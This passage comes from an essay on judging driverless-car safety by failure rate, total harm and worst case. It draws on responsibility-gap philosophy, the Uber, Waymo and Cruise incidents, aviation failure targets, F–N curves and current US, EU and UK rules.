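−ln(p) = C × N^(−c),

where C and c are constants that researchers estimate from the sample. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The exponent has gone from 9 to 6, a fall of one third. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has a one-in-10,000 chance, and the riskiest of a million has about a 1.7% chance.

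Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict harmful behavior for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The forecasts assume that the most extreme cases in the sample follow the same pattern as the worst ones in real use. They can fail if users find a new way around the model's safeguards, or if users' requests differ from those in the sample.

Small errors also grow as the forecast extends further. In the example, if the exponent actually falls by 27% with each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 requests, the riskiest of a million requests has a 0.5% chance of a harmful response. If it falls by 40%, the chance is 5%.

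Applying this method to cars is harder because nobody can measure the probability that a particular trip will end in a death. Researchers have to use measures of near misses instead, such as how close two cars came to colliding, and assume that crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. That assumption may be reasonable for a car that follows others too closely, but near misses wouldn't have predicted the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was waiting at a light, and they wouldn't predict a fault that first appears in the next software update.

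## What moral harm grows with the number of machines?

Even a precise death rate would leave out some of what people object to in driverless cars. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo in Austin stopped briefly for a school bus, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The car hit nobody, so the event doesn't affect the injury rate, but the student's parents would still have good reason to complain.

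People suffer moral harm, with or without physical injury, when someone wrongs them, puts them at risk without their consent, or leaves nobody accountable for what happened to them. Wider use of machines creates more occasions for moral harm, and a fall in injuries may or may not make up for it.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias made the classic argument that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a machine causes. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, which is fair if that person could have predicted its behavior. But a machine that learns may act in ways neither could have foreseen, and the machine itself can't take the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which nobody can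 fairly be held responsible.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each killing. If a weapon chooses its own targets, neither its programmers nor the officer who deployed it may have controlled the choice, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore opposed using such weapons. His way of ruling out each candidate for blame also applies to taxis, though his rule about killing in war does not.

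Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that the growing use of robots will leave more people wanting someone to punish when nobody deserves it. He cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and prefer punishments that fit how blameworthy someone was. As robots do more, they will cause more harm in total, even if each is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Robots lack the intentions and moral understanding that would make them deserve punishment. Their makers may not have foreseen the harm, and any remaining blame is divided among a large team, so each member bears little of it.

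Danaher accepts that insurance funds or strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was careless, could compensate victims. But compensation doesn't satisfy the wish to see a guilty person punished, and he worries that people will find a scapegoat. They might also blame the robot. In one experiment he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy and less when it explained what it was doing. A company could exploit this by designing robots that draw blame away from it.

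### Does the gap grow?

Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), doubts that responsibility gaps arise this easily. He imagines an engineer who deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks. She can't predict exactly what it will do, but if it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame for not taking more care. A gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to say when that happens.

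He also thinks any remaining gaps do little harm. Many people fear that companies will take more risks if nobody can blame them, but a company that takes careless risks is still to blame. Champagne objects in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no sense. That may be true of the phrase "responsibility gap", but it doesn't show how much harm a gap does.

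Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that any such gap exists. He argued that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including demanding an explanation, judging their character and imposing a penalty. If one of these doesn't suit a case, another may. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* proposes that people can make themselves answerable for a machine's harm afterwards, by a speech act such as publicly taking responsibility.

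Driverless taxis fit these replies fairly well. Waymo can predict roughly how many injury crashes its cars will have, though not who will be hurt. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and four million miles a week, it should expect about 140 a year, and the actual number should usually fall within about 25 of that. The forecast's percentage error shrinks as the fleet grows, so Waymo can't say that the harm as a whole was unforeseeable. That is a good reason to make it pay for injuries its cars cause. Foreseeing the harm isn't enough to show that anyone deserves punishment, because even a careful company can foresee that some crashes will happen.

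Danaher's claim that the gap widens is about gross harm. The net effect depends on how many human crashes also have nobody who deserves punishment. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes, 400 of them with nobody who deserves punishment, and the machines that replace them have 180, all with nobody who deserves it. The share of crashes with nobody to punish rises from 40% to 100%, but the number of such crashes falls from 400 to 180.

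In general, the number rises only if

machine crash rate × share with nobody to punish > human crash rate × share with nobody to punish.

Waymo estimates that the rate for its own cars is 82% below the human rate. If every machine mile replaced a human one, the number of crashes with nobody to punish could then rise only if fewer than 18% of human crashes had nobody to punish. The human share is probably higher, especially on Danaher's own standard, which requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A driver who glances away for a second doesn't meet it. So driverless cars could well reduce the number of crashes with nobody to punish, even though such crashes would make up more of the total.

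### The death in Tempe

Many people can be at fault for a death while most of the blame still falls on one of them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and cut the number of people aboard from two to one.

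Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Uber suspended its testing after the crash, as VentureBeat reports, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The only criminal conviction was that of Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

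The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure and protect the system and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including Air France 447, in which pilots suddenly had to take over from a failed autopilot. Vasquez did neglect her job, so she deserved some blame. If there was an injustice, it was that the people who designed the car and her job bore so little of the blame.

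Removing the safety operator moves this role to someone else, such as a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an agent whose mistaken "No" sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin. If the Waymo had hit a child, that answer would have been easy to blame. As fleets grow, each agent may handle more cars and so have more chances to make such a mistake, while having little say in how the cars use the answers.

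### Risk without consent

Nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the risk from cars, whether a human or a machine is driving. If every pedestrian had to agree first, there would be no traffic. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding rule, under which everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

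Ordinary driving may meet this condition for people who both drive and walk, because they put others at risk and get something in return. A pedestrian who never takes a driverless taxi also benefits if the taxis replace more dangerous drivers. But if the taxis make trips that nobody would otherwise have made by car, that pedestrian bears extra risk for someone else's ride. This burden grows with the number of cars, and it remains unfair even if a low failure rate makes it smaller.

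People can still have a say through their representatives. The Austin school district, citing 19 violations, asked Waymo not to operate at common pickup and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would comply. According to Axios, Waymo declined to suspend service in school districts because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

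Waymo could argue that its passengers would otherwise have ridden with human drivers, who also pass stopped buses. According to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the filing includes no figures. Even if Waymo's cars did better than people, the district had asked for only a limited pause. The risk fell on the children at those bus stops, and Waymo was judging its own fix.

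### When different people are hurt

A machine that reduces total injuries can still put some people in more danger. In a hypothetical city of a million people, driverless cars are much safer than human drivers for most residents but often fail to detect wheelchairs.

| | Yearly injury risk, 10,000 wheelchair users | Yearly injury risk, everyone else | Total injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 per million | 100 per million | 100 |
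| Driverless cars | 500 per million | 20 per million | about 25 |

Someone who counts total welfare and weighs every injury equally will favor the driverless cars, because each year they injure about four more wheelchair users but 79 fewer other people, a net reduction of about 75 injuries. Keeping human drivers also hurts people, even if nobody can name them in advance.

Contractualists, who ask whether a policy can be justified to each person affected, compare individual complaints without adding them up. Under the new policy, a wheelchair user's risk would rise by 400 per million. If the city kept human drivers, everyone else's risk would be 80 per million higher than under the policy. Each wheelchair user therefore has the stronger complaint, and the company should fix the fault before it replaces human drivers. But contractualism doesn't give everyone a veto. If a wheelchair user's risk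 rose by only 40 per million, the other residents would have the stronger complaint.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick examines when such complaints count. Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick argues that they can justify it to every child, since a small risk of death may be worth taking to avoid a certain disability. If the doctors knew beforehand which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect, those children would have a powerful objection.

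On this view, a city can justify driverless cars even to the person one of them later hits, provided the cars had lowered that person's risk. Critics object that this makes it too easy to accept many deaths when each person's chance of dying is small. The view also gives companies a reason not to check whether their cars detect some people less well, because a company that never checks can present the risk as equal for everyone. The argument works only if the company has first looked for such differences.

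Waymo's record shows little evidence that its cars have made pedestrians as a whole less safe. Quartz (2026) reports that they have 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. A small group could still face a higher risk that the average for all pedestrians doesn't show.

### The same mistake against the same people

Two fleets with the same failure rate can distribute their failures very differently. Suppose a city has 100 school-bus stops, and a car meets the bus once at each stop on each of 180 school days. If drivers illegally pass the bus 1% of the time at random, children at every stop will see it happen about twice a year. If instead the cars share a fault that makes them pass the bus every time at one stop and never at the other 99, the overall rate is still 1%, but children at that one stop will see it happen every school day.

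Adding cars raises the risk to the same children, and a low citywide rate does not protect them. But engineers are more likely to notice a fault that keeps appearing in one place. If they know about the fault and don't fix it, they are choosing to put particular children at risk.

Waymo's school-bus violations were less concentrated than this, but all of them affected people around school buses. In the first known case, in Atlanta, a car approached from a side street and drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). One of the incidents Austin reported in January 2026 involved a bus on a special-needs route.

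Some pedestrian-detection software is also less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In 2019, Benjamin Wilson and colleagues found that several detection systems were about five percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. In work first released in 2023, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight published pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. These tests used still images from cameras. Waymo's cars also have laser sensors and radar and follow a person over many frames, so the results can't be applied directly to them. The results still show which differences a company should check for.

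Crash data can't yet show whether autonomous cars are equally safe for everyone. Waymo lists only seven pedestrian injury crashes through June 2026 and doesn't break them down by age or skin color. If children were a tenth of the pedestrians its cars met, we would expect 0.7 of the seven crashes to involve a child if the risk were equal, and 1.3 if a child's risk were double. Seven crashes are too few to tell these cases apart. The low crash rate that makes the cars look safe overall also makes such differences in risk hard to detect.

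### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It turned onto a street where five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked from 17 mph but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

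Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Some critics called for Waymo to suspend service. Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, a local street-safety group, expressed both relief and concern, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026).

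In its defense, Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, so the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that a human-driven car would have. If Waymo's model of the human driver is right, then once she had run into the road, she was fortunate that a machine was driving.

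But the model starts the imaginary human driver at the same speed as the Waymo, so it can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly outside a school. Koopman argues that such a driver would have slowed down amid the chaos of drop-off or taken another route, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

If the Waymo had been traveling at 15 mph instead of 17, it might have stopped before it reached her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed drops by the same amount over the same distance. The square of the Waymo's speed fell from 17² = 289 to less than 6² = 36, a drop of more than 253. At 15 mph, the square is only 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped the car. The estimate is rough, since a slower car would also have been farther back when she ran out.

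The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. At that speed the car was under the limit, but it may still not have been cautious enough. NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school during drop-off, according to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It later asked Waymo how often each car had driven through a school zone, which would measure exposure, but the public copy of Waymo's reply doesn't show the answer.

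Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). That month Waymo introduced a new model of human driving that can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and avoids it early. Koopman's criticism calls for this kind of comparison, but Waymo's announcement (2026) doesn't include a new estimate for Santa Monica.

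Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries is a reason to allow its cars on the road, but it doesn't explain to the girl's family why this one was going 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. A surgeon with the best record in the hospital still owes a patient an explanation when an operation goes wrong.

There is no obvious responsibility gap in this case, because Waymo reported the collision to NHTSA the same day and regulators know whom to question. Waymo owes the family an account of how it decided on that speed and whether it has changed its mind. The answer also matters to other families, because Waymo's software applied that decision to a fleet of about 3,000 cars, whereas a human driver who goes too fast past a school decides for only one.

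## Should machines be judged by rate, total harm or worst case?

The Santa Monica collision added one minor injury to Waymo's record, so a regulator who looked only at injuries per mile would hardly notice it. Regulators can also look at how much harm a whole fleet does in a year, or at the worst harm it could do in a day, and a machine can pass one of these tests while failing another.

### What each measure misses

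A limit on the failure rate permits more harm as use grows. Mengesha and colleagues call a falling rate "mitigating" when use is growing, but total harm can still rise in that case.

A cap on total harm can increase harm if it stops machines that are safer than people. Suppose a city allows 100 injury crashes a year. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles, a fleet would reach the cap after about 150 million miles. If people then drove the next 100 million miles, they would have about 377 injury crashes by Waymo's estimate of the human rate, compared with 67 for the machines, so the cap would lead to about 310 more crashes. A cap makes more sense when machines do new work, and so replace no human harm, or when nobody knows whether they are safer than people.

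An average can hide the risk of a rare mass failure. If a shared fault has a 1% chance each year of killing 500 people, the average is five deaths a year, but there is a 90% chance that it will kill nobody in the first ten years. Judging machines by their worst possible failure would expose this danger, but a rule based only on severity would also ban flying, because an airliner could crash into a full stadium. Regulators also have to consider how likely the worst case is.

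### Aviation's one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft regulators start from an acceptable overall accident rate and use it to set a limit for each kind of failure. When British regulators wrote the standard for Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They therefore set the limit for all such failures combined at one severe accident per ten million hours.

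Checking that total would have meant analyzing every hazard on the aircraft at once. The regulators instead assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of system failure that could destroy an aircraft, and gave each an equal share:

1 per million hours × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 per billion hours.

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history. In its account, systems were causing about four accidents per ten million hours, and regulators chose one per ten million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer.

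The number 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such kinds of failure, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one catastrophe per million hours, as many as the regulators had estimated for all causes.

Nobody can confirm by test flying that an aircraft meets a target of one crash per billion hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a crash, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the crash rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if both of its flight computers fail in the same hour, and each computer fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of a crash is one in ten billion per hour, well within the target. If 1% of one computer's failures also disable the other, the chance is at least one in ten million per hour,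 about 100 times too high.

For this reason, the FAA expects manufacturers to look for causes that could disable several parts together. Its rules also forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability is tiny. But these protections apply only if engineers recognize which failures are catastrophic. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS, the program behind the 737 MAX crashes, as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. The program could therefore rely on one sensor.

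### What a fixed target allows as flying grows

The target for each kind of failure is a rate, so the number of accidents it allows grows with flight hours. If the 35.2 million jet flights of 2025 averaged two hours each, they totaled about 70 million hours.

| Flight hours per year | One kind of failure, at one per billion hours | 100 kinds, all at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | One every 100 years | 1 a year |
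| 70 million | One every 14 years | 7 a year |
| 700 million | One every 17 months | 70 a year |

Airliners do much better than this, with four fatal hull losses from all causes in 2025. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has left them unchanged since Concorde because aircraft have proved acceptably safe in service. The total has stayed low because aircraft are safer than the target requires and regulators act on the accidents that occur.

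The FAA also defines the target in words, as a limit on total failures. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. If a manufacturer builds 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, a failure that occurs once per billion hours has a 26% chance of occurring at least once. If it builds 20,000, the chance is 70%. The design still meets the numerical target, but it's hard to argue that it fits the written definition.

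To keep the total constant, regulators would have to tighten the rate as flying grew. If they accept A accidents a year from n kinds of failure, and aircraft fly E hours, then

A = n × r × E, so r = A / (n × E).

With ten times as many hours, the limit for each kind of failure would have to fall from one per billion hours to one per ten billion.

Cars are used so much more than aircraft that the same target would permit far more deaths. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or 110 billion hours at an average of 30 mph. If every car had a fault that killed one person per billion hours of driving, about 110 people would die each year. To limit the deaths to one a year, engineers would have to make them 110 times rarer.

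### Curves of frequency and deaths

Safety engineers often draw a graph, called an F–N curve, of F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Adding up F(N) for every N gives the expected number of deaths per year, because an accident that kills three people is counted once in each of F(1), F(2) and F(3).

Suppose one fleet has ten accidents a year that each kill one person, and another has one accident per century that kills 1,000. Both average ten deaths a year, but they have different curves for how often accidents kill N or more people. The first fleet's curve starts at ten a year and drops to zero after N = 1, while the second's stays at 0.01 a year up to N = 1,000.

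A regulator can then draw a line that the curve must not cross. If the allowed frequency is 10/N a year, both fleets just pass. If it is 10/N², an accident that kills 1,000 may happen only once in 100,000 years, and the second fleet has them 1,000 times too often. The Netherlands has used a steeper line like this for hazardous industrial sites. An accident there that kills at least ten people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 no more than once in ten million.

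If a fleet becomes ten times as large, independent accidents happen ten times as often, which moves their part of the curve up. A fault shared by every car may happen no more often than before but hurt ten times as many people, which moves its part of the curve to the right. Under the 10/N² line, the allowed frequency for that larger accident is one-hundredth of the frequency allowed for the smaller one.

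The Dutch limit applies to each site, so ten sites together may have ten times as many accidents as one. For driverless cars, a regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to one car, one city's fleet or everything that runs the same software. Only the last would limit the damage from a fault in the software.

In 1997 Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that the lines can lead to inconsistent decisions, because a system fails the test if its curve crosses the line at a single point, even if it would kill fewer people overall than one that passes. An F–N curve is a good way to reveal a possible mass failure, but that doesn't mean a regulator should base every decision on the line.

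### At least as safe as what it replaces

Many regulators start by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. French railway engineers call this principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A German government ethics commission applied a similar idea to driverless cars in 2017, saying authorities should license them only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

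A rule that a machine must be at least as safe as a human is easy to defend when the machine takes over existing work, because the miles it replaces become no more dangerous. But if safety is measured per mile, a machine can meet the rule and still add harm through trips that people would not otherwise have taken.

Regulators also have to decide which year's human drivers to compare machines with, because human driving changes. Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that US road deaths fell while people drove more, giving the second-lowest death rate on record for a half-year. If the human rate kept falling by 2.5% a year, it would be 22% lower after ten years. A machine that matched the human rate when regulators approved it, and didn't improve, would then have a rate 29% higher than that of human drivers.

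### Koopman's case for several tests

Koopman accepts that driverless cars should do no more harm than comparable human drivers, but he considers this only the starting point for a safety case. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous and yearly deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He expects that few people would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

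Koopman borrows "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon. A designer sets a minimum for each requirement, and a design has to meet all of them, rather than maximize one score. Koopman wants driverless cars to avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and to add no substantial risk for any identifiable group. They should have no known defects that would justify a recall, follow the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to, and never drive in a way that would lead a person to lose their license. He also wants companies to follow industry safety standards.

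His last requirement concerns total harm, and it is the only one on his list that a company could fail simply by growing. Driverless cars shouldn't make transport as a whole more dangerous by adding miles or drawing people away from buses and trains. He would measure this by harm per person in the population.

Every extra test can delay a machine that prevents injuries. Suppose a fleet prevents 1,500 injury crashes a year but has a fault around school buses that causes five. Stopping all the cars for six months while engineers fix the fault would prevent two or three crashes but allow about 750 that the fleet would have prevented. Regulators can often restrict only the dangerous part of the service, though. If keeping the cars away from school buses removed 2% of their driving, it would allow about 15 crashes over the six months instead of 750.

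Fifteen is still more than two or three, so someone who counts every injury equally would not restrict the fleet. Koopman would answer that a single total lets benefits to most people outweigh harm to the children at the bus stops. His tests work best when regulators apply them this narrowly. If failing any one test meant a complete ban, the tests could cause far more injuries than they prevented, and his framework doesn't account for that. He does agree that nobody should wait for perfection once a machine has met every minimum.

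### How much safer does the public want machines to be?

People seem to want self-driving vehicles to be several times as safe as human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, which came from self-driving vehicles for some respondents and from human drivers for others. By comparing the risks that equal shares of each group accepted, the researchers estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half the respondents would find the risk from self-driving vehicles fully acceptable only if it were about one-hundredth of today's traffic risk.

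Waymo meets the lower standard on its own figures, with injury crashes 5.6 times less frequent than the human benchmark. In the IIHS study, its police-reportable crashes were about three times less frequent, which does not meet that standard. Nobody has shown that any driverless car is 100 times as safe as a human driver.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. One reason is that many people believe they drive better than average, so they expect a car that is slightly safer than the average driver to drive less safely than they do. In other experiments, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people considered a crash more serious when a self-driving vehicle was involved, even if someone else had caused it.

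These studies help predict how people will react, but they are weaker evidence for what the law should require. A rule that cars must be five times as safe would keep cars that are three times as safe off the road, and people would be hurt as a result. The 2019 survey also presented risks as frequencies, so it doesn't show whether people would tolerate the same rate from a fleet that was in the news every day.

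### Cruise's October 2023 collision

Cruise's driverless-taxi business collapsed after a collision that barely changed its average crash rate. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

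A week earlier, Cruise had announced that its cars had 65% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers in similar conditions. By October, the cars had driven about five million miles. One more injury crash over that distance raises the rate by 0.2 per million miles, which is small compared with Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers.

The collision in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian mattered more than a single crash normally would because it exposed a fault in every car. Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles and estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such collisions annually. Many drivers would also have known to stay put after hitting someone, so people could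 reasonably see the dragging as worse than an ordinary crash.

Cruise's response made things much worse. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits, saying Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its driverless taxis.

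Nobody can tell how much of this would have happened if Cruise had been open from the start. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision the same day and kept operating, but that girl's injuries were minor. Regulators still had good reason to give the Cruise collision more weight than it would have in a total of all crashes, because it revealed a fault that would have injured more people as the fleet grew, and because Cruise's conduct made its other safety claims harder to trust.

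### What current rules require

Most current rules look at individual crashes or at a vehicle's design. Few of them track how total harm changes as a fleet grows.

| | What companies report | Mileage | Limits on fleet size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crashes that meet set criteria | Not required | Only for cars exempt from vehicle standards |
| California | Collisions, and trip data from passenger services | Required | No general limit, but the state can restrict a company |
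| Great Britain | Left to detailed regulations | Left to detailed regulations | None in the 2024 Act |
| European Union | Safety-critical events and regular performance reports | Needed to check an hourly safety yardstick | 1,500 cars of each type a year under small-series approval |
| UN Regulation 157 | Critical incidents | Not required | None |

In the United States, companies certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Its vehicle standards assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so a car without a steering wheel usually needs an exemption. Federal law lets a manufacturer sell only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. This limit doesn't apply to the ordinary cars that Waymo converts, so it depends more on whether a car has a steering wheel than on how dangerous the car is. NHTSA has also opened a separate exemption program to US-built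 vehicles (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Under NHTSA's 2025 amendment, the Standing General Order will remain in force until April 2028 unless the agency changes it, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. IIHS (2026) unsuccessfully asked for the order to include mileage, though NHTSA can still request mileage when investigating a particular problem.

Federal policy favors faster deployment with more oversight. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" and require companies to have safety management systems and share data, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026) sets out plans through 2030. It does not change any regulations itself, as Lockridge notes in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (2026).

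New federal rules may eventually look beyond crash reports. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on requirements for how driverless cars behave. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on testing such cars, which would also identify measures "to predict and to track safety outcomes". Regulators have also told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, which a company's cars can do even if its crash rate is excellent. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the warning that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

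California collects both collisions and mileage, so its agencies can calculate rates. They can also limit a fleet. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV told the company to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. (China went further after the Wuhan outage and paused new permits for the whole industry.)

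Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to judging machines by both rate and total harm. The government must write safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first requirement but fail the second by adding too many miles. The government must also monitor how the vehicles perform and publish yearly reports. It aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

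The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation. If all US driving met it, about 11,000 people would die each year, less than a third of the current number. The regulation began with small-series approval, which limits how many cars of each type a manufacturer can register. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to remove that limit, starting with automated parking.

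UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. It bars these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, a test that applies to each crash regardless of how many there are. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving more generally and sent it for a final vote.

### Assessing a fleet that grows tenfold

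Suppose a company has 2,000 driverless cars that travel 100 million miles a year, and wants to expand to 20,000 cars and a billion miles. Its cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers would have 3.5 on the same roads. Its crash rate has fallen with an exponent b of 0.2, and 60% of its miles replace human driving. It has had no fatal crash in 300 million miles.

| | Now | After tenfold growth |
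|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Injury crashes per year | 70 | 440 |
| Injury crashes avoided by replacing human drivers | 210 | 2,100 |
| Net change in injury crashes | −140 | −1,660 |
| Fatal crashes per year, 95% upper limit | 1 | 10 |
| Cars that one shared fault could stop | 2,000 | 20,000 |

A cap at the present 70 crashes would block the expansion unless the rate fell to 0.07 per million miles. The expansion could prevent about 1,500 more injury crashes a year, so the regulator should reject the cap.

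That benefit depends on what the additional miles replace. The expansion adds about 370 injury crashes involving the company's cars, while human drivers would have about 3,150 over the same additional 900 million miles, so it reduces the total only if more than 12% of those miles replace human driving. If only 10% did, there would be about 57 more injury crashes a year than without the expansion, even though the fleet as a whole would still look beneficial.

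The regulator could make the company grow in steps, to 200 million miles in the first year, 500 million in the second and a billion in the third. If nobody died along the way, the upper limit on yearly fatal crashes would never exceed three. But over the first two years, the cars would drive 1.3 billion fewer miles than if the company expanded at once, and would prevent about 2,000 fewer injury crashes. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads, they would also have about eight fatal crashes on the miles the cars would have replaced. Uncertainty about deaths is therefore a poor reason to slow this company down.

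The risk of a shared failure is a better reason to limit a fleet's growth. If harm grows with the square of the number of cars stopped at once, a blackout that stops ten times as many cars does 100 times as much harm. Before each large expansion, the regulator should make the company show in a drill that it can clear its cars from the streets when the power and phone networks fail. It should also require the company to release software updates in stages and to report its mileage and who its cars injure. If the company fails the drill, it can keep its present service but shouldn't add cars until it passes.
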